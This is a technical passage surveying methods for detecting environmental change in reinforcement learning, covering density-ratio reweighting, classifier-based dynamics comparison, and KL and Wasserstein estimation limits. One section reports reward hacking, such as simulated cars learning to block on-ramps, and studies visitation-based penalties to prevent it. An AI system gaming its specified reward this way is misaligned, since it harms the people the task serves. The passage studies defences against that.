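Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, compare training levels in this way. A level is one version of an environment, such as a maze with a particular arrangement of walls. They run the agent's current policy on each level, collect the state-action pairs, and compute the Wasserstein distance between the collections from different levels. They then favour levels that are far from their nearest neighbour, so that the agent's practice is varied. In their experiments, choosing levels by this distance worked better than choosing them by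 how much the agent could still improve, and combining the two criteria worked best.

They considered comparing the levels' settings instead, but that would ignore how the agent moves through a level. Some levels also contain random terrain, so two walking courses with nearly identical settings can be very different. They rejected KL divergence because the states visited on two levels may not overlap and because, in their view, it requires explicit estimates of both distributions. The first objection is sound, but the second is too strong, since a classifier can estimate the log ratio of the two distributions without estimating either one.

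As training proceeds, their algorithm discards its stored trajectories and collects new ones by running the current policy on all the stored levels. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. An operator whose floor has warped cannot collect new data on the undamaged floor, so they must choose the probe and record its reference window before anything changes.

Whether a probe detects a fault depends on which actions it picks. The previous section described a fault that makes both actions lead out of A with probability 0.10. A probe that picks "go" 10% of the time would miss this fault, but one that always picks "go" would detect it, because its chance of leaving A drops from 0.55 to 0.10 and its share of time in A rises from 0.35 to 0.75.

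*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls a change dormant if the deployed policy produces the same distribution of trajectories with and without it. More data from that policy cannot reveal such a change, so the paper proposes a library of diagnostic runs, each exercising one mechanism, such as a single joint. After each run, the algorithm compares the response with those predicted for a healthy mechanism and a faulty one, then updates the probability that each mechanism has changed. It next picks the run with the largest expected reduction in risk per unit of cost.

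Their method assumes that at most one mechanism has changed, and the predicted responses amount to a partial model of the environment. An operator who compares a probe's visits before and after needs no such predictions, but the probe must still exercise every part of the environment the operator wants to monitor. Running the probe takes time away from the agent's normal work, and some probes could be unsafe. Always picking "go" is harmless in a two-room example but might not be on a factory floor.

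### Reweighting the old visits

If nobody ran a probe beforehand, the old log may still contain enough information to estimate which states the *current* policy would have visited in the *old* environment. The operator can then compare this estimate with the states visited in the recent window, so that both sides of the comparison involve the same policy.

Distribution correction estimation, or DICE, is a family of methods that can produce such an estimate. Researchers mainly use it to judge a new policy from data that other policies collected, before anyone deploys the new one. DICE gives each pair of state and action in the log a weight,

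w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a),

where d_π is the current policy's visitation distribution in the old environment and d_D is the distribution of pairs in the log.

In the two rooms, using long-run shares for simplicity, "stay" in A makes up 67.5% of the old log, "go" in A makes up 7.5%, and steps in B make up 25%. A policy that picks "go" half the time would have produced shares of 25%, 25% and 50%. Dividing these shares by the old ones gives weights of 0.37, 3.33 and 2, and the agent is in A for half of the reweighted log. If the share of time in A is also 0.5 in the recent window, the new policy fully explains the drop from 0.75. If the floor has warped as well, the recent share is 0.375, and the remaining gap of 0.125 suggests that the environment changed.

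The weights are hard to find without knowing d_π. An older approach, importance sampling, weights each trajectory by multiplying together the ratio of new to old action probability at each step. "Go" is five times as likely under the new policy, so choosing it ten times multiplies a trajectory's weight by almost ten million. A few trajectories can then dominate the estimate.

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoid these products. They begin with the fact that ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is d_D(s, a) and n is d_π(s, a), the best x for each pair is the weight they want. For all pairs together, the task is to minimise

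½ E_D[x(s, a)²] − E_π[x(s, a)],

where E_D is an average over the log and E_π is an average over the current policy's visits in the old environment. The log supplies the average E_D, but nobody has data for E_π. They therefore substitute

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)],

where ν is a new function to be learned, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. Over a whole discounted run, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the ν of the next step. Only the start remains, so E_π[x] equals (1−γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)], which requires nothing but starting states and the current policy.

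One obstacle is left. The squared term contains an average over possible next states, but the log usually has only one next state for each record. Nachum and colleagues rewrite the square as a maximum over a second function ζ, which gives

min over ν, max over ζ of E_D[(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) ζ(s, a) − ½ζ(s, a)²] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)].

At the solution, ζ(s, a) is the weight w(s, a).

Lim and Yoo describe the whole family more briefly. They replace d_π with w × d_D in the flow equation, which leaves w as the only unknown, and use the old transitions in the log instead of a transition model.

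DualDICE needs those transitions, a sample of starting states and the current policy, but not the policies that produced the log. Its main condition is that every state-action pair the current policy would visit must have positive probability in the old data, with weights that stay below some finite limit. If the old policy never picked "go", the log contains no evidence of what "go" used to do. Even when the old data covers every required pair, poor overlap makes density ratios hard to estimate.

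Searching for a minimum and a maximum at the same time can make training unstable. Che, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *AVG-DICE*, review several attempts to improve on this:

- GenDICE is more stable when γ is close to 1, but its objective loses the convex-concave shape that makes a solution easier to find.
- GradientDICE restores that shape and converges when the estimate is a linear function of chosen features.
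- BestDICE combines these approaches in one general objective, though Che and colleagues still find its stability wanting.

Their own estimator replaces the min-max problem with a regression. For each state, it averages the discounted products of action ratios over all visits to that state. On simulated control tasks, it was at least as accurate as the leading alternatives, and sometimes better by orders of magnitude. The best settings varied substantially with the discount factor γ, so they recommend retuning whenever γ changes. The estimator also requires the old policy's action probabilities, which operators can record if they run the agent themselves.

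Experiments with DICE methods concern policy evaluation and training, so their use for detecting environmental change is an inference from what they estimate. The closest work is by Luo and colleagues, whose objective includes the KL divergence between one policy's transitions under the old dynamics and under the current dynamics, which is the comparison a detector needs. They use a DICE-style method to handle the missing distribution and a small buffer of recent data to represent the current dynamics. However, they aim to train a better policy and do not test whether the divergence could trigger a reliable alarm. The main risk is that an error in the weights would be indistinguishable from a change in the environment.

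### Using two classifiers

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) isolate the dynamics without a transition model in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. They train two classifiers to predict which of two environments a transition came from. One uses the state, the action and the next state, and the other uses only the state and action.

For change detection, the two environments are the old and new periods. If the classifiers are accurate and the periods contribute equally many records, each classifier's log-odds equal the logarithm of the new frequency divided by the old one. With the next state included, this logarithm contains a state part, a policy part and a dynamics part. Without the next state, it contains only the state and policy parts. Subtracting therefore leaves

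ln [P_new(s′ | s, a) / P_old(s′ | s, a)],

and the average over the new transitions is the dynamics term.

Two records from the two-room example show why both classifiers are needed. The agent leaves A in both records, but in one it does so after "stay" on the warped floor, and in the other after "go" on a sound floor, having learned to pick "go" half the time.

| | Warped floor, leaves A after "stay" | Changed policy, leaves A after "go" |
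|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with the next state | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Log-odds without the next state | −0.41 | 1.20 |
| Difference | 1.61 | 0 |

When the next state is included, both records are equally strong evidence that something has changed. Only the difference between the divergences computed with and without the next state distinguishes the fault from the new policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues designed the method, called DARC, to train an agent in one environment for use in another. They add the difference in log-odds to the reward, which discourages the agent from relying on moves that won't work in the target environment. Their experiments are also relevant to change detection. When they removed the classifier that uses only the state and action, DARC performed considerably worse on a simulated robot arm with a broken joint. They explain that a single classifier may assign a transition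 to an environment only because the agent visited that state or took that action more often there.

They also recorded the correction during training. For the first 100,000 steps, they trained the agent with an intact joint and ignored the correction, which fell steadily as the agent came to depend on the joint that would be broken in the target environment. The correction rose again once they added it to the reward. After about a million steps it was zero, which meant the agent was using only transitions that looked the same in both environments. A detector built on this quantity would therefore miss a fault that the agent had learned to avoid.

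Another experiment confirms that the classifiers need the action as an input. In one square of a small grid, "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the two environments. A random policy picked both actions equally often, so the state-to-state frequencies were the same in both environments. An earlier method whose classifier did not use the action failed in every trial, while DARC succeeded in 80%.

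The method requires the old and new records to overlap in their states and actions, because otherwise the classifiers have nothing comparable to learn from. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that, with only a few transitions from the target environment, the classifiers overfitted unless they were trained with noise added to the inputs, and that too much noise hurt performance. An operator faces this shortage just after a change, when the old log is long and there are only a few recent records. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which an agent must learn from a large fixed dataset from one environment and a much smaller one from another.

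Classification can still be easier than modelling the dynamics. On a simulated four-legged robot with a 111-dimensional state, DARC worked well while two methods that learned a transition model did poorly.

### Comparing policies in a fixed environment

If the environment stays fixed, the same distances measure how much two policies differ in behaviour. One application is preventing reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the specified reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, autonomous cars in a traffic simulation were trained to raise the average speed and learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill.

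A common safeguard penalises the agent for departing from a trusted base policy. Developers of language models usually measure the departure by the KL divergence between the two policies' actions, which is the policy term of the chain rule. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for comparing the visitation distributions instead. In a simulation of insulin treatment, one policy chose doses only slightly lower than the base policy's, but it let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

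The leak from the previous section shows how much a slight change of policy can shift the state distribution. Suppose the agent's own action now takes it to the state from which it never returns. The base policy picks this action with probability 0.001 per step and the new policy with probability 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the policy term is only 0.007 nats, but that state's share of discounted visits rises from 9% to 50%, and the state term is 0.55 nats. An operator who checks only that the actions look much the same as before could easily mistake this for a large change in the environment.

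Laidlaw and colleagues base their penalty on the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(s, a)² / Q(s, a) − 1,

which penalises visits to pairs that were rare under the base policy more heavily than KL does. Suppose the specified reward and the true reward have correlation r over the base policy's visits, and measure each improvement over the base policy in standard deviations. If the new policy visits no pair that the base policy never visits, they prove that

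true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [specified improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The true reward therefore rises whenever the gain in the specified reward exceeds the square-root term. They also show that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

The experiments mostly support the theory. In the insulin simulation, the base policy scored −72.6 thousand on the true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to −599 thousand. The best action-based penalty gave −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy, while the best visitation-based penalty gave −47.6 thousand. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4 thousand. The best visitation-based penalty also beat the best action-based one in the other three environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. However, in the traffic simulation, a chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than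 one on actions, and only penalties on states and actions together did better than both.

In *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024) use the Wasserstein distance to measure learning. They sum the distances between the state-action visitation distributions of successive policies throughout training, then divide the total by the direct distance from the first policy to the last. They call this ratio the "effort of sequential learning". A value of 1 means the agent took the shortest route. They also calculate the share of the total movement that brought the agent closer to the final policy.

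This example counts only the rooms, not the actions. Suppose the agent first lowers its rate of "go" from 10% to 5%, then raises it to 50%. Its share of time in A goes from 0.75 to 0.80 and then to 0.50. With the rooms 1 apart, its visitation distribution moves 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 in total, while the direct distance is 0.25. The effort is therefore 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4, and 86% of the movement brought the agent closer to its final policy.

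Nkhumise and colleagues use these measures to compare learning algorithms, but an operator could use the distances between successive policies as a baseline for detecting environmental change. If learning in a stable environment typically shifts the state-visitation distribution by 0.05 between two periods, another shift of 0.05 gives little reason to suspect that the environment has changed. A shift of 0.30 is worth investigating, although in this example learning alone produced it.

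## Estimating KL divergence from visited states

The calculations so far used known probabilities. An operator has only two lists of visited states. The reference window contains N visits drawn from an unknown distribution Q, and the current window contains M visits drawn from an unknown distribution P. Estimating KL(P‖Q) from these lists is easy when the state is one of two rooms, difficult when it is a vector of a dozen joint angles, and often infeasible for longer vectors.

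### Counting visits

With only a few states, the operator can count the visits to each one and put the resulting shares into the KL formula. The result is infinite as soon as the current window contains a state that the reference window lacks. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, avoid this by adding a constant c, close to 1, to every reference count. For K states, their estimate is

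Σ_s p_s ln (p_s / q_s), with p_s = a_s/M and q_s = (b_s + c)/(N + Kc),

where a_s and b_s are the numbers of current and reference visits to state s.

For the two rooms, with 4,000 steps in each window and A's share falling from 75% to 50%, c = 1 gives the correct 0.144 nats. If 40 of the current steps are in the cupboard, which has no visits in the reference window, and the rest are split evenly between the rooms, the estimate is 0.169 with c = 1 and 0.238 with c = 0.001. If the reference window were ten times longer and still had no cupboard visits, the c = 1 estimate would rise to 0.192. For a new state, the size of the estimate depends mostly on the constant and the length of the reference window.

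No estimator avoids this problem. Bu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is infinite even with two states, however many visits the estimator uses. Suppose the agent now spends half its time in a state that never appeared in 10,000 reference visits. If the state's old probability was one in a million, the divergence is 6.2 nats. If it was 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the divergence is 114 nats. The reference visits would almost certainly look the same in both cases.

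Estimation becomes possible if the density ratio P(s)/Q(s) has a known upper bound f. The smoothed estimate then requires the number of current visits, M, to be well above the number of states, K, and the number of reference visits, N, to be well above K × f. With 1,000 states and a ratio of at most 20, it requires well over 1,000 current visits and well over 20,000 reference visits. The best possible estimator requires fewer visits by a factor of about ln K, which is about 7 here. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) also finds this logarithmic saving.

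The estimate is also positive when nothing has changed, because chance makes the two sets of counts differ. In that case, if all states are well visited, the estimate averages about (K−1)/2 × (1/M + 1/N), which is 0.025 nats for 100 states and 4,000 independent visits in each window. Consecutive steps of a moving agent carry less information than independent visits. In the two rooms before the change, for example, 4,000 consecutive steps give an estimate of the share of A that is only as precise as one from 1,000 independent visits.

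### Measuring distances to neighbours

Joint angles and positions almost never repeat exactly, so there is nothing to count. Dividing each coordinate into ten bins gives a million cells for six coordinates. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, analyse an estimator that uses distances between states instead. Its inputs are the two windows and a small whole number k, and its output is

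(d/M) Σ_i ln (ν_i / ε_i) + ln [N / (M−1)],

where d is the number of coordinates and the sum runs over the current visits. For each current visit, ε_i is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other current visits, and ν_i is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference window.

A short distance means that states are densely packed. Suppose the position of a robot's hand has three coordinates, and at one current position ε is 1 cm and ν is 2 cm. A ball of radius 2 cm has eight times the volume of a ball of radius 1 cm, so if the windows are the same size, the current visits are about eight times as dense there as the reference visits. This position contributes ln 8 ≈ 2.1 nats to the average. The last term of the formula corrects for windows of different sizes.

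Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, give 3, 5 and 10 as typical values of k. Increasing k makes the estimate less noisy but also less local, which adds bias. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) compared three versions of the estimator for the simpler case where Q is known. In four dimensions, the most reliable version let k grow as the square root of the number of samples.

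Researchers already apply such estimates to the states agents visit. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) uses nearest neighbours to estimate the KL divergence between the visitation distributions of different policies. *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares episodes by using the same two neighbour distances to estimate the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL.

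The method fails in some ordinary situations. If an arm returns to exactly the same resting position more than k times, ε is zero there and the formula is undefined. If the log records a hundred positions a second, each position's nearest current neighbours are usually the readings just before and after it. This makes ε too small, so the estimate is positive even without a change. Thinning the log, or skipping neighbours that are close in time, reduces this error.

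Another error occurs near walls and joint limits, where the estimated density is too low because part of the ball around a state covers space the agent cannot reach. *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* (2020) describes a variant that avoids this error by pooling the windows and comparing how many of a state's nearest neighbours come from each window.

### The cost of dimension

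Zhao and Lai calculate how fast the bias shrinks when both windows contain N independent visits. If the densities stay above some positive level and then stop abruptly at a boundary, the bias is at most of order (ln N / N)^(1/d). If they are smooth everywhere and have tails like a Gaussian's, it is of order N^(−2/(d+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. In this second case, the bias shrinks more slowly if the tails are heavier. The variance falls roughly as 1/N in any dimension if the density ratio is bounded.

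These rates determine how much longer the windows must be to halve the bias, ignoring logarithms.

| Coordinates, d | Densities with sharp edges | Smooth densities with Gaussian-like tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 6 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 64 times |
| 20 | about a million times | 2,048 times |

Suppose an estimate from 1,000 visits has a bias of 0.4 nats and the operator wants to reduce it to 0.1. With two coordinates, 16,000 visits are enough. With ten, the operator needs about four million visits if the densities are smooth and a billion if they have sharp edges. At a hundred readings a second, collecting them would take eleven hours in the smooth case and four months in the other, even if every reading were independent.

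Zhao and Lai checked the rates by simulation. For uniform distributions in one, two and three dimensions, the bias fell as N to the power −1.01, −0.51 and −0.34; the predicted exponents were −1, −0.5 and −0.33. For two Gaussians with different means, whose density ratio has no upper limit, the variance fell more slowly than in the other tests.

They also prove that these rates are nearly minimax optimal, so no method has a much better worst-case error over the same classes of distributions. A better method must use extra knowledge that an operator often has, such as the exact limits of a joint. Corrections that use known boundaries can beat the sharp-edge rate. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, find the same boundary effect when estimating the entropy (a measure of spread) of a single distribution. The bias is of order N^(−2/d)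 in the interior and N^(−1/d) at the edges, so the edge bias dominates. They also show that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad for a uniform distribution on a rectangle that is long and thin enough, like a corridor.

The error on real data can be smaller or larger than these rates suggest. In a test on binary images, *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found that the estimate was reliable for 6 to 15 dimensions, but above that it was too low, and increasingly so as dimensions were added.

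If nothing has changed and N = M−1, then ν and ε have the same distribution, so their biases cancel and the estimate averages zero in any number of dimensions. High dimensionality therefore distorts the measured size of a change more than it increases false alarms.

### Training a classifier or a score

A neural network can estimate the density ratio without measuring distances. It is trained as a classifier to tell two equally large windows of visits apart, and its log-odds estimate the log ratio. This follows the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, except that the classifier here takes only states as input. Averaging the log-odds over current visits held back from training gives an estimate of KL(P‖Q).

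A related method trains a network to compute a score f(s) for each state. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which holds for every bounded score:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f(s)] − ln E_Q[e^f(s)].

Here E_P and E_Q are averages over the current and reference distributions. The two sides are equal when f is the log ratio, ln [P(s)/Q(s)], and adding a constant to f does not change the right-hand side. For the two rooms, a score of 0 for A and 1 for B gives 0.5 − ln(0.75 + 0.25e) = 0.143, close to the true 0.144. Raising the score of B to 2 gives only 0.046. Training adjusts the score to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

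The formula gives a lower bound only if its averages are exact, but here they are estimated from the two windows using a network's scores. A network that memorised both windows could score every current state 100 and every reference state 0, and the formula would then return 100 nats whatever the true divergence. Evaluating the score on fresh visits prevents this, but the average of e^f can still depend almost entirely on reference states that are too rare to appear in the window.

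*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) shows that, even with the ideal score, the number of samples must grow in proportion to e^KL to keep the variance steady. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) shows that, for large windows, N times the variance of the second term is at least e^KL − 1. To reduce that term's standard deviation to 0.1 nats, the operator needs at least about 16 independent reference visits when the divergence is 0.144 nats, 15,000 when it is 5 nats, and 2.2 million when it is 10 nats. Clipping the score reduces the variance but adds bias.

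Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, prove that a neural network with one hidden layer can reach an error of order N^(−1/2) in any dimension if its width grows in proportion to N. This is consistent with Zhao and Lai's result because Sreekumar and Goldfeld assume much smoother densities. An operator can rarely check this assumption, and a wall or a joint limit may well violate it.

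Their proof also assumes that training finds the best weights. Foss (2025), in *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*, avoids this assumption with an algorithm that uses fixed, random hidden weights. Its error bound has two terms. One shrinks as neurons are added, and the other shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of samples, so halving the second term takes eight times as many samples.

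Experiments are less encouraging than the theory. In *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (2026), a neural estimator's results varied more than those of a rank-based method, especially in higher dimensions. The comparison favoured the rank-based method, which added up one-dimensional estimates, because the test distributions had independent coordinates, which robot states rarely have.

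### The ln N limit

An operator may want a guarantee such as "the divergence is at least 15 nats, with 99% confidence". McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such a guarantee is nearly always unobtainable without an enormous number of samples. Let B be any rule that takes as input N independent samples from Q, an allowed error rate δ, and possibly the exact distribution P. Suppose B is distribution-free, meaning that whatever P and Q are, it returns a number no greater than KL(P‖Q) with probability at least 1−δ. Then, for any Q and any N of at least 2, B returns at most ln N with probability at least 1−4δ.

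With 10,000 reference visits, the largest KL divergence that can be certified is 9.2 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Certifying 20 nats would take at least 485 million visits.

The proof replaces Q with a mixture that draws a state from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Each state's probability under the mixture is at least 1/N times its probability under P, so the divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. With probability (1−1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, N draws from the mixture all come from Q and look exactly like N draws from Q itself. A rule that is safe for the mixture must therefore return at most ln N for Q too, except in a small share of cases.

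With 10,000 reference visits, an operator cannot rule out that the old agent spent one ten-thousandth of its time behaving exactly as the new one does. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates this limit for an operator who has only samples from the two distributions.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so an estimator may still return 50 nats and be right. The nearest-neighbour formula can return such a value, but the result then depends on assumptions about how the densities behave where there is no data. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a moderate number of samples is enough for neural estimation of the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

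### Detecting a change and measuring it

To detect a change, an operator only has to rule out a divergence of zero, so the ln N limit is rarely an obstacle. In *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) analyse an example that shows the difference between detecting a divergence and estimating its size. Two Gaussians have standard deviation 1 and means −m and m. The log ratio at position x is 2mx, and the KL divergence is 2m².

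When m = 5, the true divergence is 50 nats. With 10,000 visits in each window, there is a better than 99% chance that every reference visit is below zero and every current visit is above it. A simple classifier can then separate the windows perfectly, and training increases its slope without limit, although the correct slope is 10. The estimated divergence is meaningless, and Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to avoid this failure grows exponentially with m². But twenty visits from each window are enough to detect the change. If the distributions were the same, the chance that all twenty current values would exceed all twenty reference values is one in 138 billion.

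Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call such a gap a "density chasm". In their experiments, classifiers gave poor density ratios once the divergence exceeded about 20 nats, even when they separated the samples almost perfectly. Estimates can also fail at smaller divergences. Rhodes et al. compared a Gaussian of width 1 with one a million times narrower, much like the positions of a joint before and after it seizes. The divergence is 13.3 nats, assuming both have the same centre. A classifier with one adjustable parameter was still far from the correct value after 10,000 samples, and exponentially more data reduced its error only linearly.

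The limit matters when an operator wants to rank changes by size. Suppose one fault moves an arm's resting position by 10 standard deviations and another moves it by 32. Under the Gaussian formula the divergences are about 50 and 500 nats, but with 10,000 reference visits a guaranteed lower bound will usually be at most 9.2 nats for both. The operator can tell that a change occurred in each case but not which fault moved the arm further. Small divergences are slow to detect. At 0.001 nats per independent visit, reaching odds of twenty to one in favour of a change takes about 3,000 visits, even when both distributions are known.

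An infinite divergence can also be hard to detect if it comes from a state the agent rarely enters. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a cupboard, a window of 100 independent visits has a 37% chance of not including the cupboard. A change is easy to notice if the agent spends much of its time in states that used to be rare.

### When the windows do not overlap

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when one process visits states that another reaches rarely or never, and distinguishes three levels of weak support. It covers whole trajectories, but the levels also apply to visited states.

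| Level | Condition | Example | KL(current‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support non-coverage | The agent now reaches states that had probability zero before | The cupboard | Infinite |
| Thin overlap | Every current state was possible before, but the density ratio has no upper limit | Two Gaussians with different means | Can be finite, but hard to estimate |
| Singularity | The distributions have no probability in common, or lie on thin sets such as curves and have no ordinary densities | An arm that always rests at one point, now a centimetre to the left | Infinite if they have none in common |

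Thin overlap and non-coverage call for different responses, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating non-coverage as an extreme case of thin overlap. Capping large ratios stabilizes the estimate, but it cannot show how often the old agent would have entered the cupboard.

They claim that a gap at a single step makes the two distributions over trajectories mutually singular, meaning that no trajectory could come from both. This is too strong, because if the agent enters the cupboard in 1% of its runs, the other 99% could still have come from the old environment.

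Their calculation of how thin overlap worsens as visits accumulate is more useful. In the two-room example, the average squared density ratio under the reference distribution is 1.33 for one visit, 18 for a block of ten independent visits, and three trillion for a block of a hundred. This growth is a good reason to compare distributions of single states instead of whole trajectories.

Several remedies keep the estimate finite or make it easier to compute, but each gives something up.

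Replacing Q in the denominator with the mixture αP + (1−α)Q keeps the ratio from exceeding 1/α. With α = 0.1, the largest ratio is 10 and the divergence is at most 2.3 nats. Chen and colleagues note that change-point detectors already compare adjacent windows in this way. But large differences then produce similar ratios. A state that has become a hundred times more common has a ratio of 9.2, and one that was impossible before has a ratio of 10.

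The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Characterizing Policy Divergence for Personalized Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it to group policies by the states they visit. For the two rooms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.034 nats. Adding the cupboard raises it only to 0.037, while KL(current‖reference) goes from 0.144 to infinity. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values but loses most of the evidence provided by a single state that is impossible under the reference distribution.

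When the current and reference distributions overlap little, Rhodes and colleagues create intermediate distributions by blending samples from the two in gradually changing proportions. They train a classifier for each neighbouring pair and multiply the estimated ratios. Each pair is hard to tell apart, so the classifiers must learn accurate ratios. The method produced divergence estimates of more than 30 nats. However, errors can build up along the chain, and each classifier is applied to states unlike those it was trained on. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this mismatch harmful, but *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) reports that it can significantly degrade the estimate, and proposes training one classifier on several distributions at once instead. The ln N limit still applies to both methods, so neither can guarantee a large estimate without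 further assumptions.

Choi and colleagues instead train an invertible network that moves the two sets of samples closer together. Invertible transformations preserve the density ratio exactly, so the operator can estimate it from the transformed samples. The method requires training a generative model on both windows first.

Adding noise to both windows makes even singular distributions overlap, but the KL divergence then depends on how much noise is added. For the arm that moved a centimetre, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm gives 0.5 nats, and a standard deviation of 1 mm gives 50 nats.

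### Choosing the direction

KL(current‖reference) averages over the current visits, so it is large when the agent spends time in states it rarely visited before. KL(reference‖current) averages over the old visits, so it is large when the agent stops visiting states it used to visit.

*The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021) gives an example of two distributions over five outcomes, one with probabilities 0.5, 0.47, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other with 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. If the first is the current distribution and the second is the reference, the agent now spends 47% of its time in a state that used to take up 1%. KL(current‖reference) is then 1.48 nats and KL(reference‖current) is 0.59 nats. If the change is reversed, the agent has mostly abandoned that state and the two values swap.

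The two directions differ more if a door jams and the agent never leaves room A. KL(current‖reference) is then ln(1/0.75) = 0.29 nats, whereas KL(reference‖current) is infinite because room B no longer appears in the current visits. If the agent instead stops visiting a state that took up 1% of its time and otherwise behaves as before, KL(current‖reference) is only 0.01 nats, so the change is hard to detect in this direction. The nearest-neighbour formula for this direction is computed only at current visits, so it has no term for the abandoned state.

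Soon after a change, KL(current‖reference) can usually be estimated more reliably than KL(reference‖current), because the distribution in the denominator needs the larger sample, as Bu and colleagues' conditions show, and the reference window is normally the longer one. With KL(reference‖current), a state may look abandoned only because the agent has not yet had time to return to it. An operator who needs to know about abandoned states can compute both divergences, but should use a longer current window for KL(reference‖current).

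## Estimating Wasserstein distance from visited states

An operator can compute Wasserstein distance from the distances between visited states, without estimating the probability ratio that KL divergence requires. The operator gives every visit in a window equal probability, then calculates the Wasserstein distance between the distributions for the two windows. This is called the plug-in estimate, and it is routine to calculate for small windows. How close it is to the distance between the true visitation distributions depends mostly on the number of state coordinates.

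### Sorting, matching and the dual form

In one dimension, sorting is enough. Suppose a robot's hand moves along a rail, and the log has reference positions of 4, 1, 9 and 2 cm and current positions of 6, 3, 10 and 1 cm. Sort both lists and pair them in order: 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 6, and 9 with 10. The gaps are 0, 1, 2 and 1 cm, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 1 cm. For windows of any length, Chewi and colleagues give the formula

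W₁ = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt,

where F(t) and G(t) are the shares of current and reference visits at or below position t. Sorting a million visits takes about 20 million comparisons.

States with several coordinates have no natural order, so the operator solves a linear programme, which minimises a linear cost under linear constraints. With M current and N reference visits, the unknowns are the M × N entries of a transport plan. The entries for each current visit sum to 1/M, those for each reference visit sum to 1/N, and no entry is negative. If the windows are equally long, some optimal plan pairs every current visit with exactly one reference visit. Two windows of 4,000 visits give 16 million entries. The running time of standard exact methods can grow as the cube of the window length, so doubling both windows may multiply the running time by eight. If the agent has only 100 possible states,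 the operator can first count the visits to each state and then solve for 10,000 entries, however long the windows are.

The same distance has a dual form:

W₁(P, Q) = max over f of E_P[f(s)] − E_Q[f(s)],

where f is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that f(s) and f(r) never differ by more than the ground metric c(s, r). For the two rooms, 1 apart, f(A) = 0 and f(B) = 1 give 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, the correct distance. Every allowed f gives a lower bound and every transport plan gives an upper bound. If the two bounds agree, both are optimal.

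A neural network can represent f when the linear programme is too large. Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Running Away from the Past*, use this approach to make an agent explore states unlike those in its past. Their ground metric is the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps from one state to another. The Lipschitz condition then means that f can change by at most 1 in a single step. They train the network to maximise the difference between the two averages and penalise steps on which f changes by more than 1.

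The estimate is too low if the network is too simple or training stops early. It can be too high if f breaks the Lipschitz condition. For example, a slope of 1.2 between the two rooms would give 0.30 instead of 0.25. The penalty of Le Tolguenec and colleagues averages over sampled steps, and each step that meets the condition can offset violations on other steps by a small amount, up to a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, f could change by almost 2 on one step in a hundred without raising the average above zero.

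If the network's function f is within e of the best function at every state, the estimated distance is off by at most 2e. An operator rarely knows e but can solve the linear programme on a few hundred visits and compare the result with the network's estimate for the same visits.

### Sinkhorn and sliced versions

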